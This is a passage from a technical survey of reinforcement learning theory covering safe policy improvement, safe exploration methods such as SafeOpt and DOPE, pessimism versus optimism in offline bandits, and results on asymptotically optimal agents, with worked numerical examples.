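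With neural networks or other function approximators, covering the best policy is not sufficient by itself. Methods that learn Q-functions directly usually also assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying one step of the value update to any function in the approximator's class gives another function in that class. Uehara and Sun point out that enlarging the class can destroy this property, so a more flexible network isn't automatically safer. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, reports a proof that it is insufficient to assume only that the class can represent the value function of a single policy, even with several other conditions added. The tutorial's author suspects that representing the value function of every policy would be enough if the data came from actually running a policy and covered the best one, but this question was still open when the tutorial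 appeared.

In practice nobody can compute C* from the dataset, because it depends on the best policy, which the agent is still trying to find. Steier recommends estimating substitutes, such as the ratio of visits for the candidate policy, before deploying that policy. If coverage looks poor, he advises reporting a range for the policy's value and keeping the existing practice until there is more data.

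## Proofs for safe reinforcement learning: baselines and safety limits

A hospital that replaces a working treatment policy needs to know above all that the new one is no worse. With few records, the bounds for fixed datasets don't settle this, because they can exceed the whole difference between the best policy and current practice. Safe policy improvement aims at a different guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ must satisfy

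V(π̂) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ,

where π_b is the policy now in use, also called the baseline, and ζ is a small tolerated loss.

An agent that learns by acting can also do harm while it is still learning. Safe exploration requires it to stay within a safety limit the whole time, again with high probability.

### Testing a policy on held-out records

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a fifth of the recorded trajectories to search for a single candidate policy and the rest to test it. The algorithm computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value from the test data. If the bound reaches a floor chosen by the user, typically the estimated value of the current policy, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Because the algorithm tests only one candidate, the chance that a candidate below the floor passes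 stays at δ, however many policies the search considered.

The method uses importance sampling to estimate the value of a policy that nobody has run. It multiplies the return of each recorded trajectory by the product of the ratios π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) over all steps, so courses of treatment that are more likely under the new policy than under the doctors' policy count for more. This needs no world model, but the weights can become extreme. For example, if the doctors give a certain dose half the time at each of twelve decisions and the new policy gives it 90 percent of the time, a course with that dose throughout appears on average once in 4,096 records and gets a weight of 1.8¹², or about 1,157. The estimate then depends on a few rare records, and each additional decision makes this worse.

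Thomas and colleagues tried three lower bounds. One uses a concentration inequality, like the Hoeffding margin but suited to extreme weights, and is strictly valid. The others, a t-test and a bootstrap that resamples the data, are only approximately valid but much tighter. In a simulation with skewed data and a permitted error rate of 5 percent, the strict bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, so it was much looser than necessary. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, the strict version produced an improvement from 900 trajectories, or from 400 when cross-validation limited how far the candidate policy could move from the old one. In repeated use, the bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories.

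*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) also reports how often the repeated procedure accepted a policy below the floor. The permitted rate was 5 percent. The procedure never accepted such a policy in a small gridworld or in a digital marketing task built from company data, and it did so less than 0.6 percent of the time on Mountain Car. The tested version reuses old test data in later rounds, which the proof doesn't fully cover. The paper also understated the risk of repetition. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound on the chance of accepting any unsafe policy over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 at twenty rounds, so it gives no guarantee from that point on.

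### Comparing both policies in the same world model

A test of this kind accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. If records are plentiful for most patients and scarce for a few, uncertainty about those few can block a change that would help everyone else. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from a set M of plausible world models and choose the policy that solves

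max over π of ( min over ν in M of ( V_ν^π − V_ν^π_b ) ).

Keeping the old policy gives an improvement of 0 under every model in M, so the maximum worst-case improvement can't be negative. If the true model is in M, the new policy's true improvement is at least as large as its worst-case improvement over M, so the new policy is no worse than the old one.

The method compares the two policies under each model, whereas the usual robust test compares the new policy's worst case with the old policy's best case, which may come from different models. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the new policy earns 11 and the old one 10 under a favorable model, and they earn −9 and −10 under an unfavorable one. The new policy is better by 1 under both models, but the usual test rejects it because −9 is less than 10.

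The solution may have to be a randomized policy. In another of the paper's examples, one change to the old policy gains 1 in the first model and nothing in the second, while another does the reverse. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss gains 1/2 on average in both models.

Petrik and colleagues bound the loss against the best policy by

(2γR_max/(1−γ)²) · ( e(π*) + e(π_b) ),

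or by the old policy's own loss if that is smaller. Here R_max is the largest reward and e(π) is the average model error over the states and actions that π visits. Unlike the near-optimality bounds, this one also depends on accuracy about the old policy, although records of that policy are usually the ones a hospital has.

Finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the model as exact for the old policy's actions, which reduces the problem to ordinary robust planning. On a simulated grid of customer states, this approximation improved on the old policy even with few samples, while planning in the learned model without pessimism sometimes did much worse than the old policy. However, if the old policy tries every action occasionally, the approximation assumes no model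 error anywhere and loses all its pessimism.

### Copying the old policy where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces a simpler rule that runs efficiently. The user sets a threshold m. If the data contain fewer than m records of an action in a given state, the new policy must take that action there as often as the old policy, called the baseline, did. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least m records. Laroche and colleagues describe this as asking the baseline for help when the agent doesn't know whether it knows, so the baseline fills the role that a mentor does for other agents.

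Their theorem gives the tolerated loss as

ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) · √( (2/m) · ln(2SA·2^S/δ) ) − ( V̂(π̂) − V̂(π_b) ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible value and V̂ is value in the learned model. The first term covers the model's error, and the second subtracts the improvement that the model predicts. The proof treats each stretch of copied behaviour as one composite action, so the learned model needs to be accurate only where the new policy has a choice. It requires that the old policy collected the data.

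The threshold m is a parameter of the algorithm rather than a property of the dataset, so one rarely tried action no longer weakens the guarantee for all the others. But the bound is very loose at small thresholds. Laroche and colleagues tested the rule on a grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a largest possible value of 1. For m = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first term of the bound is about 181. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million records for each state-action pair. At the thresholds people use, the evidence for safety comes from experiments.

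The lost improvement is easiest to see in a single state. This example is from Laroche and colleagues, except for the last row, which adds the average estimate under each policy. The relaxed rule is a variant that may lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it.

| Action | Estimated value | Records | Old policy | Copying rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | too few | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
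| 2 | 2 | enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | too few | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average estimate | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Always taking action 4 would raise the average to 4 if its estimate is right. The copying rule therefore gives up 1.0 of a possible improvement of 1.4. It also keeps taking action 1, even though that action looks bad, because there are too few records to be sure. An action that the old policy never takes has no records, so the new policy never takes it either.

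In the grid experiment, the old policy had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the data generation and training 100,000 times and measured the average over the worst 1 percent of runs. Planning in the learned model without pessimism often produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets, because a few actions still had only one or two records. Penalizing rarely tried actions did very well on average at a strength of 0.003, but some runs on small datasets were disastrous. At 0.002 or below, the penalty method behaved like ordinary planning, and at 0.004 or above, the agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. The copying rule beat the old policy even in its worst runs, except that it fell slightly short with low thresholds and datasets of ten trajectories. The relaxed rule did even better,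 although it has no safety proof.

On randomly generated problems, only the copying methods were safe when the old policy was very good. When the old policy was bad, almost any change improved on it, and the copying methods were too cautious on small datasets. They were also not completely safe when a random policy had collected the data and both the threshold and the dataset were small.

Laroche and colleagues tested the copying rule on a simulated helicopter controlled by a neural network, replacing exact counts with a rough measure of similarity to recorded states. Over 300 runs, the rule improved the average result at every threshold of 1 or more, and the worst tenth of results at thresholds of 8 or more. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) softens the all-or-nothing threshold and reports better safety and average performance at a setting of 10 records.

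### Growing a safe set

An agent that can run its own tests can gather the missing records, provided no test does harm. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that chooses settings one trial at a time, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). They evaluated it on film recommendation and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an error bar for every setting, including untried ones. The original version requires the quantity being maximised to stay above a threshold h. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several separate limits for tuning robots.

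The agent starts from a few settings known to be safe and assumes that safety changes by at most L per unit of distance. If l(x) is the lower confidence bound on safety at a setting x, then a new setting x′ is safe whenever

l(x) − L·|x′ − x| ≥ h.

Suppose that L = 2 and that the lower bound at setting 1.0 is 0.4 above the limit. Safety cannot fall below the limit within 0.4/2 = 0.2 of that setting, so the agent can certify everything between 0.8 and 1.2 without testing it. It can then test 1.2 and repeat the calculation. The table shows the search as it moves to higher settings.

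| Setting tested | Lower bound above the limit | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.4 | 1.20 |
| 1.20 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| 1.45 | 0.3 | 1.60 |
| 1.60 | 0.1 | 1.65 |

The steps shrink as the safety margin does. If safety actually falls to the limit at 1.7, stays below it until 1.9 and then recovers, the agent approaches 1.7 but never crosses it. The agent won't find the best setting if it is at 2.3, even though 2.3 is safe. SafeOpt's convergence guarantee covers only the best setting reachable from the start under the safety limit. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains how to construct the reachable set by adding settings that the smoothness assumption certifies as safe until there are no more to add.

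The search can also stop where there is no danger. If the device has settings only at intervals of 0.1, each step requires a lower bound of at least 0.2. The agent therefore can't cross a stretch of settings whose true margin is 0.15, even though all of them are safe.

The agent uses pessimistic estimates to determine which settings it may test, and optimistic estimates to help choose among them. SafeOpt identifies settings that might be the best, based on their upper confidence bounds, and settings at the edge of the safe set where a favourable result would certify new ones as safe. It then tests whichever of these has the widest error bar. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) argues that SafeOpt is inefficient because it expands the safe set in every direction, including those already known to be poor, and proposes a method that expands only towards settings that could still be optimal.

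### Keeping a way back

SafeOpt can jump directly to any certified setting, but a vehicle has to travel between states. A crater floor may be safe to stand on, yet the vehicle cannot leave if every way out is too steep. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) therefore add a state to the safe set only if it passes the smoothness test, the agent can reach it from the current safe set, and the agent can return through certified states.

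The proof is by induction. The starting states are safe by assumption. If every state certified so far is safe and the error bars are valid, the smoothness inequality implies that every newly certified state is safe. The error bars hold for all states and times simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, so with that probability every certified state is safe. The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, so only safety and reward are uncertain.

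Once its error bars are small enough, the agent pursues an optimistic estimate of the reward inside the certified set. Its value is then within 2b/(1−γ) of that of the best policy restricted to the safe, reachable states, where b is the remaining half-width of the error bars. This half-width must exceed L times the radius over which the estimator averages its measurements. Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, a radius of 1 and γ = 0.99, so the theorem can't guarantee a loss below 16, when the largest possible total is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

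They tested the method on a 40 × 40 map of real Martian terrain, where a slope limit of 29 degrees ruled out a sixth of the map. The method never violated the limit, while SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, violated it once during exploration. Neither method had a violation on an artificial grid. One violation on one map is little evidence that the new method is safer, and they had set SNO-MDP's error bars by hand. The difference in computing time is clearer, as the exploration phase took 0.79 seconds with the new method and 10.73 seconds with SNO-MDP.

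When the dynamics are also uncertain, the agent needs a guarantee that its controller can recover from any state a test reaches. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) defines this using the region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller brings the system back to its target. The agent starts with a safe policy, a Gaussian-process model of the dynamics, and a Lyapunov function, which measures distance from the target and should fall at every step. It certifies a region only where this measure falls even under the pessimistic end of the model's predictions. The paper proves that, with high probability, the estimated region lies inside the true one and the agent's tests never take the system out of it. As the region grows, the agent can improve its policy over more states. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) adds a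 guarantee that exploration finishes in finite time. Its agent needs to reduce uncertainty only near the boundary of the certified region.

### Limits on expected cost

A constrained decision process gives every action a cost as well as a reward, and sets a limit on the expected total cost per episode. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, combine pessimism about cost with two kinds of optimism. Let u_c and u_p be the margins of error for the costs and for the transition probabilities, H the number of steps in an episode, and Δ the gap between the limit and the expected cost of a known safe policy. In terms of rewards, the agent plans with

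cost: ĉ(s,a) + u_c(s,a) + H·u_p(s,a)

reward: r̂(s,a) + (3H/Δ)·u_c(s,a) + (H²/Δ)·u_p(s,a),

and it also picks the most favourable transition probabilities within the margins. Pessimism about cost alone would keep the agent away from unfamiliar actions and leave it unable to learn that they are cheap. The bonus on reward draws it towards those actions as far as the cost limit allows.

At first the margins are so wide that no policy may satisfy the pessimistic limit. The agent therefore follows the safe policy for an opening phase of about S²AH⁴/Δ² episodes, up to constants and logarithms. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy it uses respects the limit, and its regret over K episodes grows as

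S·H³·√(AK) / Δ.

Halving the gap doubles this bound and makes the opening phase four times as long. In one of the paper's tests, a device streams video and may use a fast, costly service for up to an expected five steps out of ten, while the safe policy uses it for about one. Ignoring constants, the formula gives an opening phase of about 550,000 episodes for this test.

Bura and colleagues averaged their results over 20 runs and found no violations by their method, while an algorithm without pessimism about cost violated the limit heavily. An earlier algorithm that was pessimistic about cost but optimistic only about reward was also safe, but it kept using the safe policy for so long that its regret remained high. These results concern expected cost, so a policy that uses the fast service for all ten steps in half of its episodes, and never in the rest, respects the limit of five. Limiting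 expected cost is acceptable for a streaming budget, but not for a harm that must not happen even once.

Recent work treats the amount of pessimism as something to tune. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) penalises both reward and cost for model uncertainty. When the task was to swing up a pole attached to a cart, a larger penalty kept the agent within its limits more consistently, while a smaller one gave higher performance. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead collects data with a separate policy that uses an optimistic, low estimate of cost, to counter overly cautious exploration. An unfamiliar action can then look harmless because the agent hasn't tried it, so SafeOpt's inductive safety proof doesn't apply.

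### When the assumptions fail

All the guarantees for safe exploration assume a starting point already known to be safe. Without one, the agent has no permissible first action, and if the starting point is actually unsafe, the inductive safety proof fails at its first step. The starting point also determines how much the agent can learn, since unsafe settings may separate it from other safe ones.

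The smoothness constant L is harder to justify. In the worked example, setting L at 4 would halve the certified distance to 0.1 and slow the search. Setting it too low is dangerous. If safety can change by 4 per unit and the agent assumes 2, it will certify a setting 0.2 away that could be 0.4 below the limit. No finite number of tests can rule out a steep drop between two tested points, so L has to come from knowledge of the device or the patient. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) avoids specifying L by relying on the Gaussian process alone, so safety depends entirely on its error bars.

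Those error bars are often not valid. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants known to them uses heuristic error bars instead of the ones in the theorem, so the safety guarantee no longer holds. This is partly because the theoretical error bars can be so wide that the agent never explores, and partly because they require a bound on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness. Engineers can rarely derive such a bound from what they know. Fiedler and colleagues offer a version with tighter valid error bars and another whose safety proof needs L but not the norm. Murali and colleagues also avoid the norm, but their error bars still require L and the noise level of the sensors.

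## Proofs about exploration: what a pessimist never learns and what an explorer risks

### An arm that nobody has tried

Suppose an agent will play a two-armed bandit for 100 rounds, receiving a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The dataset contains enough pulls of one arm to leave no doubt that its success rate is 0.5, but no pulls of the other. The agent treats all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely for the untried arm.

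A pessimist values the untried arm at 0, the lowest rate the evidence allows, and never pulls it. The agent earns 50 on average, whatever the untried arm's true rate. Every round adds evidence only about the known arm, so the agent never gets a reason to switch. This is consistent with the guarantees for fixed datasets, which compare the agent only with policies that the data cover.

An agent that knew from the start which arm was better would earn 50 if the new arm is worse and 75 on average if it is better. The two cases are equally likely, so it would average 62.5, and exploring can gain at most 12.5. A simple way to get most of that gain is to pull the new arm ten times and keep it if it succeeds more than five times.

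| True rate of the new arm | Pessimist | Ten trials first | Knows the better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 47.1 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 67.3 | 70 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Average over all rates | 50 | 60.2 | 62.5 |

If the new arm never gives a reward, each trial loses half a point and the plan loses 5. An agent that gave up if its first three trials failed would lose only 1.5 in that case, but it would reject an arm with a reward rate of 0.7 about 3 percent of the time. The average of 60.2 depends on the prior. If untried arms never have a reward rate above 0.3, the plan always loses.

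Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, ran a version of this problem with 1,000 recorded pulls of the known arm. They trained an ensemble of reward models, which disagreed roughly ten times as much on the unseen arm as on the known one. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always chose the known arm. An agent that maximised its average return over the ensemble tried the unseen arm briefly and then settled on one of the two. It did slightly worse than the penalised agent when the unseen arm was worse than the known one, and clearly better when it was better.

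Exploring also takes time to help, and in the last round it gains nothing. With two rounds left, a trial of the new arm succeeds half the time, and a success raises the arm's estimated rate to 2/3. After a failure, the agent can return to the known arm. The expected total is 0.5 + ½(2/3) + ½(0.5) = 1.08, compared with 1 for the known arm alone. If the known arm's success rate were 0.6 instead, exploring would raise the expected total only in runs of four rounds or more.

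Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, study agents that start with a dataset and then keep acting for an unknown number of rounds. They recommend choosing by the lower confidence bound in short deployments and by the upper bound in long ones. If only one round remains and every arm but one has many records, an agent using the upper bound tries the unexplored arm and has no later round in which to use what it learns. Their algorithm moves between the two rules and performs nearly as well as the better one at any point.

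### Pessimism and the usual worst-case test

When the agent can't learn anything after deployment, optimism looks pointless. Yet Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proved that it passes the same worst-case test as pessimism. They consider rules that give arm i the score

average reward of arm i + α/√nᵢ,

where nᵢ is its number of records, and choose the arm with the highest score. A negative α gives the LCB rule, α = 0 gives the highest-average rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule. Xiao and colleagues hold the numbers of records fixed and look for the largest expected loss over all reward distributions of a standard class with means between 0 and 1. For K arms and every α between −√(2 ln(K/δ)) and +√(2 ln(K/δ)), this loss is at most

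12 · √( ln(K/δ) / n_min ),

where n_min is the number of records of the least-tried arm and δ is a small number that depends on K and n_min. They also prove that no rule can guarantee a loss below a constant multiple of 1/√n_min. By this test, all these rules are therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

Each rule has its own worst case. If one arm has 1,000 records and another has four, the second arm's mean is uncertain by roughly a half. The pessimist may pass over the second arm when it is much better than the first, and the optimist may choose it when it is much worse. The test compares these two losses, which occur in different worlds and are of similar size.

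Pessimism has some advantage when the rules are compared on individual problems. The LCB rule does well whenever some good arm has many records. The optimistic rule needs many records of every arm that is worse than some good one, which is harder when there are many arms. Suppose that five of ten arms, picked at random, have unlimited records and the rest have one each. Xiao and colleagues' bound on the loss is then lower for the LCB rule than for the optimistic rule with probability at least 251/252. With two arms, one of them well recorded, the figure is only 1/2. In their simulations, as the number of arms grew, the LCB rule soon did better on nearly all randomly generated problems, but the optimistic rule did better on problems built so that the best arms had few records.

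A more ambitious goal is a rule that comes close to the best achievable loss on every problem. Online bandit theory has a standard of this kind, but Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule can meet their version of it with fixed data. Consider a rule for two arms that chooses arm 1 only if its average leads by a certain margin. This rule still meets the worst-case standard, and it almost never errs when arm 2 is clearly better. The opposite rule, which requires the same lead from arm 2, almost never errs when arm 1 is clearly better. No single rule can stay close to the better-suited rule's loss in both cases. In at least one of them, the ratio between the two losses grows without limit as records accumulate.

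### A criterion that favours pessimism

Xiao and colleagues then propose dividing each loss by the difficulty of the problem. They measure difficulty by the error in estimating the best arm's value when the identity of that arm is already known. This error is roughly 1/√n*, where n* is the number of records of the best arm.

With this weighting, the LCB rule is nearly optimal. Its loss is at most on the order of √(ln N) times the difficulty, where N is the total number of records. For the optimistic and highest-average rules, the ratio of loss to difficulty grows without limit on some sequences of datasets, even after dividing out the logarithmic factor.

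If the best arm has 10,000 records, the difficulty is about 0.01, so an optimist that loses 0.3 by picking a barely tried arm gets a ratio of 30. If the best arm has only four records, the difficulty is about 0.5, so a pessimist that loses 0.3 by missing that arm gets a ratio of 0.6. The criterion therefore penalises an agent much more for missing a good arm with many records than for missing one with few.

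So an agent doesn't need pessimism to achieve the best worst-case loss for given numbers of records. The case for pessimism is that its loss shrinks when the data cover the best policy well, even if they cover other policies badly. Xiao and colleagues call their result a characterisation of pessimism, which is fair because someone who cares most about finding neglected treatments could reasonably choose different weights.

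Rashidinejad and colleagues found the LCB rule optimal for most levels of coverage, which seems to conflict with Xiao and colleagues' result. Sentenac and colleagues explain that the two analyses take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues fix C* first, which limits how rare the best arm can be in the data, while Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records for each arm and let any arm be the best. A hospital whose doctors usually choose well is closer to the first situation, so it has good reason to use the LCB rule.

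If an agent has a prior it trusts, it can judge its regret under the posterior instead. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) argues that relying on lower confidence bounds is "inherently flawed" for this purpose, and proposes an algorithm that directly minimises an upper bound on the regret. A lower bound is computed for each arm separately, but regret depends on differences between arms. In the linear problems the paper studies, the errors of different arms can be linked, and separate bounds don't account for this.

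### Policies that keep learning after deployment

Most offline methods produce a static policy, which responds to a given state the same way every time. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) instead aims for a Bayes-adaptive policy, which maximises value averaged over the posterior and can respond to everything the agent has observed since deployment. Training still uses only the fixed dataset, but the learned policy specifies how to act after each possible unexpected observation.

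This kind of planning treats the identity of the true model as a hidden part of the state. Each new observation shifts probability toward the models that predicted it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an optimal policy needs only the current state and these updated probabilities. In the bandit example, the numbers of successes and failures are all the agent needs to know about the new arm.

Ghosh and colleagues use a corridor to prove that static policies can fail badly. The agent starts in the middle, n steps from each end, and gets a reward of −1 for every step. One end has an exit, and the posterior gives each end a probability of 1/2. An adaptive agent walks to one end and, if there is no exit, walks to the other. This takes either n or 3n steps, for an average of 2n. A static policy can't remember which end it has visited. If it always moves right, it never finds an exit on the left,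 so it has to move at random in at least some places. They prove that every static policy takes at least n²/2 steps on average. For n = 100, the adaptive agent needs 200 steps on average and the best static policy at least 5,000.

The corridor shows the value of memory more than that of averaging. A worst-case planner with memory would also walk to one end and then the other, which takes at most 3n steps. But memory doesn't help a worst-case planner with the untried arm. In the model where that arm gives no reward, every trial is a loss, so the planner never tries it.

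Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar failure in a room with four doors, where a picture shows which door is unlocked. A static policy that misreads the picture keeps trying the same locked door. In their experiment, a pessimistic ensemble tended to get stuck before it reached any door. Some members rated each direction as good and others rated it as bad, but all of them rated standing still as neutral, so standing still had the highest lower bound.

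### Two coverage ratios

Ni and colleagues set out to prove that Bayes-adaptive policies can beat worst-case policies on skewed data, and to relate the advantage to coverage. For each state and action, they measure how wrong a model ν is by the squared total variation distance between its predictions and the truth. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. They then define

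C(π,ν) = (average error of ν where π goes) / (average error of ν on the dataset),

where the numerator uses the states and actions that π would visit if ν were true. The robust coverage ratio of π is the largest value of C(π,ν) over the set M of plausible models, much like the coefficient that Uehara and Sun use. For the Bayesian coverage ratio, one averages the numerator over the posterior, averages the denominator in the same way, and then divides.

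The two can differ enormously. Suppose the posterior gives 99 percent to a model with an average error of 0.01 both on the data and where π goes. The remaining 1 percent goes to a model that is exactly right on the data but has an error of 1 where π goes. The robust ratio is infinite because of the second model. The Bayesian ratio is

(0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1) / (0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 2.

Ni and colleagues prove that the Bayesian ratio never exceeds the robust ratio when both use the models in the posterior. They also bound the loss of the Bayes-adaptive policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

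F · √C_B, where F = (8R_max/(1−γ)²) · √( ln(|M|/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of records, R_max is the largest reward, and C_B is the larger of the Bayesian ratios of the best policy and the Bayes-adaptive policy. The bound can therefore be weak if the Bayes-adaptive policy goes where the models are wrong, even when the data cover the best policy. Pessimistic methods do not require the data to cover the learned policy as well.

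Their main theorem states that, for some dataset, set of models and posterior, the Bayes-adaptive policy beats the worst-case policy by more than

F · ( √C_R − √C_B )

with at least some positive probability, where C_R is the robust ratio of the worst-case policy. The proof assumes that γ exceeds 1/2, that the posterior includes the true model, and that every model in the posterior fits the data about as well as the best-fitting one. It establishes that such a case exists, and makes no claim about skewed datasets in general.

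The case is again a two-armed bandit. One arm has a known rate of 1/2. The other arm's rate is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and the arm appears too rarely in the data to tell which. Its true rate is 1/2 + ε. The worst-case policy always takes the known arm and loses ε/(1−γ).

However, the proof wrongly assumes that C_R is at least 1. The worst-case policy never pulls the rarely recorded arm, and both models agree about the other arm, so the numerator in the paper's definition of C_R is 0, which makes C_R 0 as well. The theorem's bound is then zero or negative, so it does not show any advantage for the Bayes-adaptive policy. In simple problems one can calculate the advantage directly, as in the table for the untried arm, but the proof does not establish how it depends on the coverage ratios.

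Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the theory of adaptive offline learning as "largely open". They argue that offline training should leave uncertain actions available for later trials if the policy will keep improving after deployment. They acknowledge that relaxing pessimism brings back overestimation, and that some pessimism may still be necessary. The earlier paper also presents a practical algorithm based on the Bayesian approach, which was competitive with leading pessimistic methods on standard benchmarks.

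Maximizing average reward doesn't keep an agent out of traps. Suppose the first pull of the untried arm could break the machine and end all rewards. The ten-trial plan would still average more than 50 if the chance of this were below about 17 percent, so the agent would accept the risk.

### Agents that must try everything

A designer might want an agent that eventually performs optimally wherever it finds itself. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this aim. Rescale value so that 1 means the maximum reward forever, and let h_t be everything that has happened up to time t. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment ν,

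V*_ν(h_t) − V_ν^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1,

where V*_ν is the best achievable value. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. The weak version requires only that the average of this shortfall over time goes to zero. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can satisfy the strong version, but their result concerns deterministic agents. A later agent, Inq, which explores at random, satisfies it under ordinary geometric discounting.

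Both versions measure the shortfall from the agent's current position. If the agent has fallen into a trap, no policy could do better from there, so its shortfall is zero. This makes asymptotic optimality a much weaker requirement than low regret, since regret is measured against what the agent could have earned from the beginning.

Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the demand is dangerous. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability ε. The agent will therefore, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call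 this loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can't reach any danger must have lost much of its power to act.

The proof first shows that the agent must try every computable plan infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it passes a cliff infinitely often but tries some plan there, such as driving off, only five times. Imagine a second environment that behaves like the real one until the sixth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and the agent behaves the same way in both environments because it never makes the sixth attempt, which would distinguish them. In the second environment, the agent repeatedly passes up a value of 1, so its shortfall doesn't go to zero. This contradicts the assumption that it becomes optimal in every computable environment. The proof extends the argument to plans of several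 steps by induction on the length of the plan.

If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. With ε = 1 percent, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.7 percent. For weakly optimal agents, the same conclusion holds only for dangers that remain accessible for a positive fraction of the time.

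The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the real environment never approaches the maximum, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. Otherwise the agent could stop exploring once no imaginary environment offered anything better. The theorem also gives no timescale, so an agent might run for a very long time before it tries something fatal. Most importantly, it applies only if the agent must succeed in every computable environment, including absurd ones in which the sixth drive off a cliff leads to endless reward. A designer can avoid the conclusion by dropping that requirement.

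Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming the agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption may have misdirected research on safe exploration, because methods that depend on it don't account for the failures that matter most.

### Optimists and Bayesians that stop exploring

An agent with a finite list of models doesn't have to try everything. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an optimistic agent for a finite set of deterministic environments. The agent finds the model in which it could earn the most reward and follows the best policy for that model. If an observation contradicts the model, the agent discards that model and chooses again.

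Each contradiction removes at least one model, so there can be only finitely many. After the last one, the agent receives exactly what its chosen model predicts. That model promised at least as much as any other on the list, including the true one, so the agent must now be acting optimally. Sunehag and Hutter also prove that its value is more than ε below the best achievable for at most

|M| · ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ)

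steps. With ten models, γ = 0.9 and a tolerated shortfall of 1 out of a possible 10, this is about 230 steps. For random environments, the agent discards a model once the data are much less likely under that model than under the best-fitting one, and the guarantee then holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

The optimist explores only where some remaining model predicts more reward than the agent can otherwise get, so it can leave most of the world untried. But it ignores how probable each model is. If one model out of a thousand predicts great rewards at the bottom of a cliff, the agent drives off the cliff. The guarantee still holds afterwards, because no action could earn a wrecked agent any more reward.

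A plain Bayesian agent does weigh the probabilities, and this can make it stop exploring while a better action remains undiscovered. Suppose a safe action pays 0.5 every time, and an untried action pays either 1 every time, with probability 1 percent, or nothing. With γ = 0.9 and value on the scale from 0 to 1, one trial followed by the better action is worth

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.456,

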